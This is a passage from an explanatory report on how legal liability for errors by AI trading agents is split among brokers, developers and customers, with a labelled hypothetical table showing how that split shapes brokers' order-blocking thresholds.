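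Foster and Sherman (2026), two House Democrats, and five colleagues raised this gap in a letter to the SEC on 23 June. Their 13 questions include whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces any of her broker's obligations, what liability the developer carries, and when the agent or its developer must register. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as order-size limits, trade approvals and a process for disputes. They argue that the brokers' disclaimers create uncertainty about who is legally responsible.

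Foster and Sherman asked for answers by 31 July. In August, Finder wrote that no public reply from the SEC had been reported. In October, Pan reported that no single federal law comprehensively divides liability among an agent's developer, the company that deploys it and the user. A Senate bill introduced that month, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would make developers and operators liable in some cases where an agent hacks computers, so it would not cover an agent that buys the wrong fund by mistake.

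### How liability changes the checks

Whoever pays for mistakes has a reason to prevent them, but a broker that pays for only one kind of mistake may set its checks badly. The example below uses invented figures and is not evidence of how brokers behave. Suppose again a wrongly passed rebalance costs $600 and a wrongly blocked one costs the customer $60. By the earlier formula, the gateway should block an order when the chance that the customer doesn't want it is above 9.1%. Now suppose each block also costs the broker $1 in lost revenue and support, and the broker considers only its own costs.

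| Who pays | Broker's cost of a false pass | Broker's cost of a false block | Broker blocks above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer pays for both mistakes | $0 | $1 | Never |
| The broker pays for false passes | $600 | $1 | 0.17% |
| They split the cost of false passes | $300 | $1 | 0.33% |
| The broker pays for both mistakes | $600 | $61 | 9.2% |

Under the present terms, the broker in this example would block nothing. If it had to refund every false pass, it would block even orders that were more than 99% likely to be wanted. Splitting the cost equally barely helps. The broker sets roughly the right threshold only when it also pays for false blocks, which are harder to prove and to value.

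Real brokers also care about their reputation, their regulators and keeping customers. Coinbase lets customers cap their agents' trades, and Robinhood turned trade approvals on by default, although both leave the losses with the customer. So the present terms leave brokers some incentive to build checks, but they may influence which checks a broker prefers. A confirmation screen gives the broker evidence that the customer agreed, even if she didn't read it. Comparing an order with her 60/40 target is more likely to find the mistake, but it also creates a record showing that the broker could have known about the mistake.

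Making brokers pay could also lead them to refuse outside agents, or to admit only a few they have tested. That would protect customers from some bad agents but leave them with less choice. Customers might also take less care if they knew that someone else would cover losses from a mandate they hadn't read. Refunding only the part of a loss above $50 would give customers some reason to check the mandate, without leaving them to bear a $6,000 mistake.

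Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that keeping AI developers liable for what they build was the best way to guarantee safety. A developer can fix a fault in its model for every customer at once, which no broker can do. But it doesn't control the broker's limits or price feeds, so it would be a poor choice to bear the loss when a sale fails because the gateway used yesterday's price. Freshfields suggests that financial institutions share the risk with developers by contract. A broker could agree to pay when its gateway breaks a limit, and the developer could agree to pay when its model reverses a clear instruction. To apply that agreement, they would need a record of the customer's instruction, the agent's request and the gateway's decision. If a customer connects her own agent, each company may have only part of that record.
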